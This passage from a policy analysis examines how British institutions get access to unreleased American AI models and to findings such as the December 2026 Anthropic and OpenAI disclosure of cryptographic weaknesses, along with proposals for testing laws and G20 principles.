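Pre-release testing also covers the letter's main subject badly. A tester who receives a finished model can measure how well it does research tasks, but not how many copies the developer is already running on its own research or how much faster that research is going. The institute depends on what companies choose to disclose about both. Byrne complained at the same meeting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

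Burnham had some information that did not depend on American companies or officials. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The government can learn from these reports what attackers are already doing in Britain, but tests of unreleased models are still the better guide to what they may be able to do next.

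### Proposals for a right to test

Byrne's committee called for new laws on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models. Several others also concern information: there is no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no mandatory reporting of incidents. The committee also wants the government to be able to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

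The main objection is that, as the committee concedes, most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could get around this by making tests a condition of selling a model in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to either cooperate or delay or give up their British sales.

Such a law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers. It would work best for models on general sale, which the institute can at least test after release. The models that governments most want to know about early are often the ones that companies keep to themselves or share with only a few American partners.

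American law could also override a British right to test. If Commerce repeated its June order, a company that gave a model to British testers without a licence would risk criminal penalties in the United States. The September request was not legally binding, so a company with a legal duty in Britain could have told the White House that it had to let the British test any model it planned to sell there. This is probably the strongest case for legislation, though the White House could respond by turning its request into an order.

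Another objection is that compulsion might make companies less cooperative. Under voluntary arrangements, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institute models with some safeguards removed, internal documents and frequent meetings with their engineers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it could hardly make staff volunteer their concerns about it. Staff might be more careful about what they said if the institute could use their answers to block a release. The committee itself says that voluntary cooperation has enabled the institute's work and needs protection. One solution would be to have a separate regulator enforce access while the institute remained a research body.

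The US government would probably also object to a British testing law. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and the Trump administration had already suspended most of a technology deal with Britain, partly over digital rules. A testing law could become part of that dispute.

Burnham has so far concentrated on international rules. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, for 2027, and Burnham wants an agreement there. On 30 November he proposed four principles as the start of a conversation:

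- humans should keep control of AI at every level
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts should be able to check how well developers manage those risks
- AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave most prominence to human control, but its third principle matters more for the institute's access to information. Burnham suggested that the experts might be embedded in the AI companies. British experts working at Anthropic or OpenAI could learn how the companies use unreleased models in their own research, which the institute can't find out from a finished model. But they would presumably need the companies' agreement, and a White House that objected to sharing models with Britain could object to this too.

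American policy on safety shows some signs of changing. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but on 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to Reuters. This would give American officials more information, some of which they could share with allies, but it does not give the British institute any right to receive the reports.

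A written American assurance would address the September problem more directly than most of these proposals. The US could promise, for example, that British testers may start at the same time as American ones, or no more than a week later. None of the public agreements between the two governments contains such a promise, and the reported reversal did not include one. Britain's partnership with Canada, announced two days after the Telegraph's story, cannot provide it either, since neither country controls the models.

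## The December 2026 disclosure of weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about the weaknesses from an American partner agency. This is the clearest public case of an ally getting an important finding about American AI through a confidential briefing.

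Governments, banks and hospitals around the world use many of the same mathematical methods to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed (Anthropic, 2026). A software company can fix an ordinary bug with an update, but a weak method has to be replaced in every system that relies on it, which can take years. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should also withstand attacks by future quantum computers. NIST has already issued standards for it, and the companies said that their findings did not affect those standards.

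### A week of warnings

Earlier that week, on Monday 30 November, Anthropic had published research, also done with unreleased models, on a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that by Wednesday the NCSC had reached a similar conclusion and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. British officials did not need an American briefing to reach this conclusion, because the papers were public.

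The warnings about the other, unpublished discoveries started the same Wednesday.

| Date | Who | Made public | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | National Security Agency (NSA) | A "significant threat"; operators of the most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods | The methods affected and the nature of the discoveries |
| 2 December | NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use; no "immediate and widespread threat" | The same |
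| 3 December | NCSC | The discovery is new and valid, and came through classified American channels | The methods affected, who found the weaknesses, and whether quantum computers are involved |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They had found the weaknesses; they will switch their own systems by mid-2027 | The methods affected, how they found the weaknesses, and exactly when |

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American notices of 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The notices may have been written for different readers. The NSA's own notice was for classified and military networks, which foreign intelligence services attack patiently, while its joint statement with the other two agencies was about digital infrastructure in general. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology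 officer, made a similar distinction the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security".

Whitehouse also said that questions about who made the discovery were "for NSA". Two days later the companies identified themselves, after consulting American officials on "what to disclose and when". Britain had the information before the public did, but the companies and the US government decided when the public would hear the rest.

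The vagueness of the disclosure did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. By Saturday an American official was saying that people didn't need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

### When the briefings took place, and for whom

The companies say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the dates of those reports, outsiders cannot work out how long the US government knew before its allies did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) relays a Reuters claim of 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and the others in November. The same article places the order to stop in the week of the public warnings, so the dates are uncertain. If October is right, the NSA was worried at least a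 month before it issued a public warning.

The NCSC also has not said when it was briefed. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, responded to the American advisory on the day it came out, in the NCSC's own call for urgent action. That suggests the NCSC had some advance notice, possibly months, although Horne could have written the response from the public text that day.

It is unclear whether the United States briefed Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All three belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States and Britain, so American officials had a secure way to tell them and no obvious reason to leave them out. In June the Five Eyes issued a joint warning about frontier AI, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In December the Americans and the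 British issued separate statements instead of a joint one. This is weak evidence that the other three were left out, since five governments need time to agree on a text.

The position of Japan and of EU bodies, which are outside the Five Eyes, is also unclear. Some EU governments have their own intelligence ties with Washington and may have heard that way. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of web traffic, said the company had received a briefing. At least one private company therefore knew more than any government that had only the public notices.

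### The part of the AI institutes

CAISI signed neither of the American notices. Its parent body, NIST (2026), expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards in a short statement late on 3 December and urged organisations to adopt them faster. It based this confidence on "recent research results reported by Anthropic". Soghoian takes these to be the papers of 30 November, in which case the statement does not cover the secret findings.

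CAISI could still have been involved. The companies say only that they told "the US government", and both have agreements under which CAISI tests their unreleased models. CAISI may have been among the first to hear, or it may have learned from the news on Wednesday.

The same uncertainty applies to the UK AI Security Institute. In the published remarks, Whitehouse described a classified exchange with an American partner but did not mention the institute. The institute's testers might not have found the weaknesses even with early access to the same models. Testers can learn from a test of hacking skills that a model is unusually good at mathematics without finding a particular weakness, which may take researchers weeks of directed work to uncover.

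This was a briefing from Washington, one of the four channels through which allies learn about American models, and the visible part of it went through intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which has shared secrets about codes with the NSA and its American predecessors since the 1940s. The two agencies would probably have handled this discovery in much the same way if the US AI Safety Institute had never become CAISI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of Trump's AI task force, spoke for the administration alongside the companies on 5 December.

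### The case for telling one government first

Naming a weak cryptographic method helps attackers, even without explaining the attack, because attackers then know where to look. This is more dangerous now that a capable model can do much of the searching. Sharing the details with another government also adds people who might leak them and computers from which a spy might steal them.

The first government told of the discovery must also be able to act on it. The United States has the NSA's mathematicians to judge the discovery and NIST to revise the standards, and many of the companies that need to change their products are American. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight of them, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance on the day it appeared. When these companies upgrade their services, foreign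 customers benefit without knowing what was wrong. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get the rest of the improvement.

This is a better case for secrecy than the White House made in September, when it wanted American systems secure before British testers got new models. Those testers would have been looking for dangers, whereas the companies knew of specific flaws that an attacker could try to use.

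But these reasons support withholding the details from the public much more than from an ally that can keep a secret. They also weaken with time. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a hostile laboratory finds the same weaknesses in January, an ally that hasn't been briefed won't know where it is exposed.

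### What an unbriefed ally loses

Suppose the health ministry of a country outside the Five Eyes has 1,000 systems to convert and can manage 20 a month, so the work will take more than four years. If the ministry knows which method is weak, it can start with the systems that use that method for their most sensitive records. If it has only the public notices, it knows it should hurry but not which systems to convert first, and it may keep sending its most sensitive messages by the weak method. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline, so the ministry can't safely convert everything at once.

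An ally that has not been briefed still knows in general what to do. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, considered several possible explanations for the warnings. He said that no public information made any of them more or less plausible, but that moving to post-quantum cryptography would be the right response to all of them.

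The briefing did not change Britain's plans much either. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Whitehouse insisted that the British deadlines "aren't optional", but the NCSC left them unchanged, with the highest-priority systems due to switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had brought their own switch forward by years. The NSA's more urgent notice covered only the most sensitive networks, so it doesn't show that the two governments disagree. A better comparison will be possible when NIST publishes the faster timetable it has promised for retiring older methods in civilian use.

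### What Britain could check

Whitehouse told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but did not say whether British mathematicians had checked this themselves.

How easily allied governments could have checked the attacks depends on the kind of attack and on what the Americans gave them. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages, and the other on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why the first is easier to check. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could run it and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, which is harder to confirm.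 A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

If the briefing included the full method, the NCSC could have confirmed the weakness and worked out which British systems it affects. If the briefing was only a summary, "valid" means that British officials trust the NSA's judgment.

Even with the full method, they would have to take several things on trust. They can't tell whether the Americans passed on everything that both companies had found. They can compare the discovery with published work and with GCHQ's own secrets, but not with the NSA's, so they can't fully confirm that it is new. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, and says that only people with access to classified information could tell. There is no public evidence that it did. But the NSA collects foreign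 intelligence as well as protecting American networks, and an ally might reasonably wonder whether a briefing was timed to help intelligence collection or to protect networks.

Allies that haven't been briefed can check very little. They can study the post-quantum standards, which are public, but have to take the companies' word that the secret findings don't affect those standards. They could also look for the weaknesses themselves, though probably with less help from the best American models. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models so that they don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions, these safeguards will also block government cryptographers in allied countries such as Canada and Germany.

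### A first look at later discoveries

The NSA may want to make this order of events permanent. Wheatley relays a Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, that the agency wants the first look at any new code-breaking discovery that AI makes possible. The agency also reportedly intends to require security clearances for researchers at private companies who do this work.

It is unclear how widely such a rule would apply or how the NSA could enforce it. Experts told Reuters that the rule would probably shut out the companies' foreign staff, even from their own research. British scientists at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, for example, could find a weakness in the codes that protect British hospitals and then lose access to their work. Soghoian objected that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since researchers in other countries can make the same discoveries.

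Allies would lose most from the rule in cases like those of July, when Anthropic published the HAWK and AES attacks. Neither attack affected any system in use, and every government could read about them on the same day. If the NSA gets the first look at all such discoveries, it could decide whether allies read about the next one.
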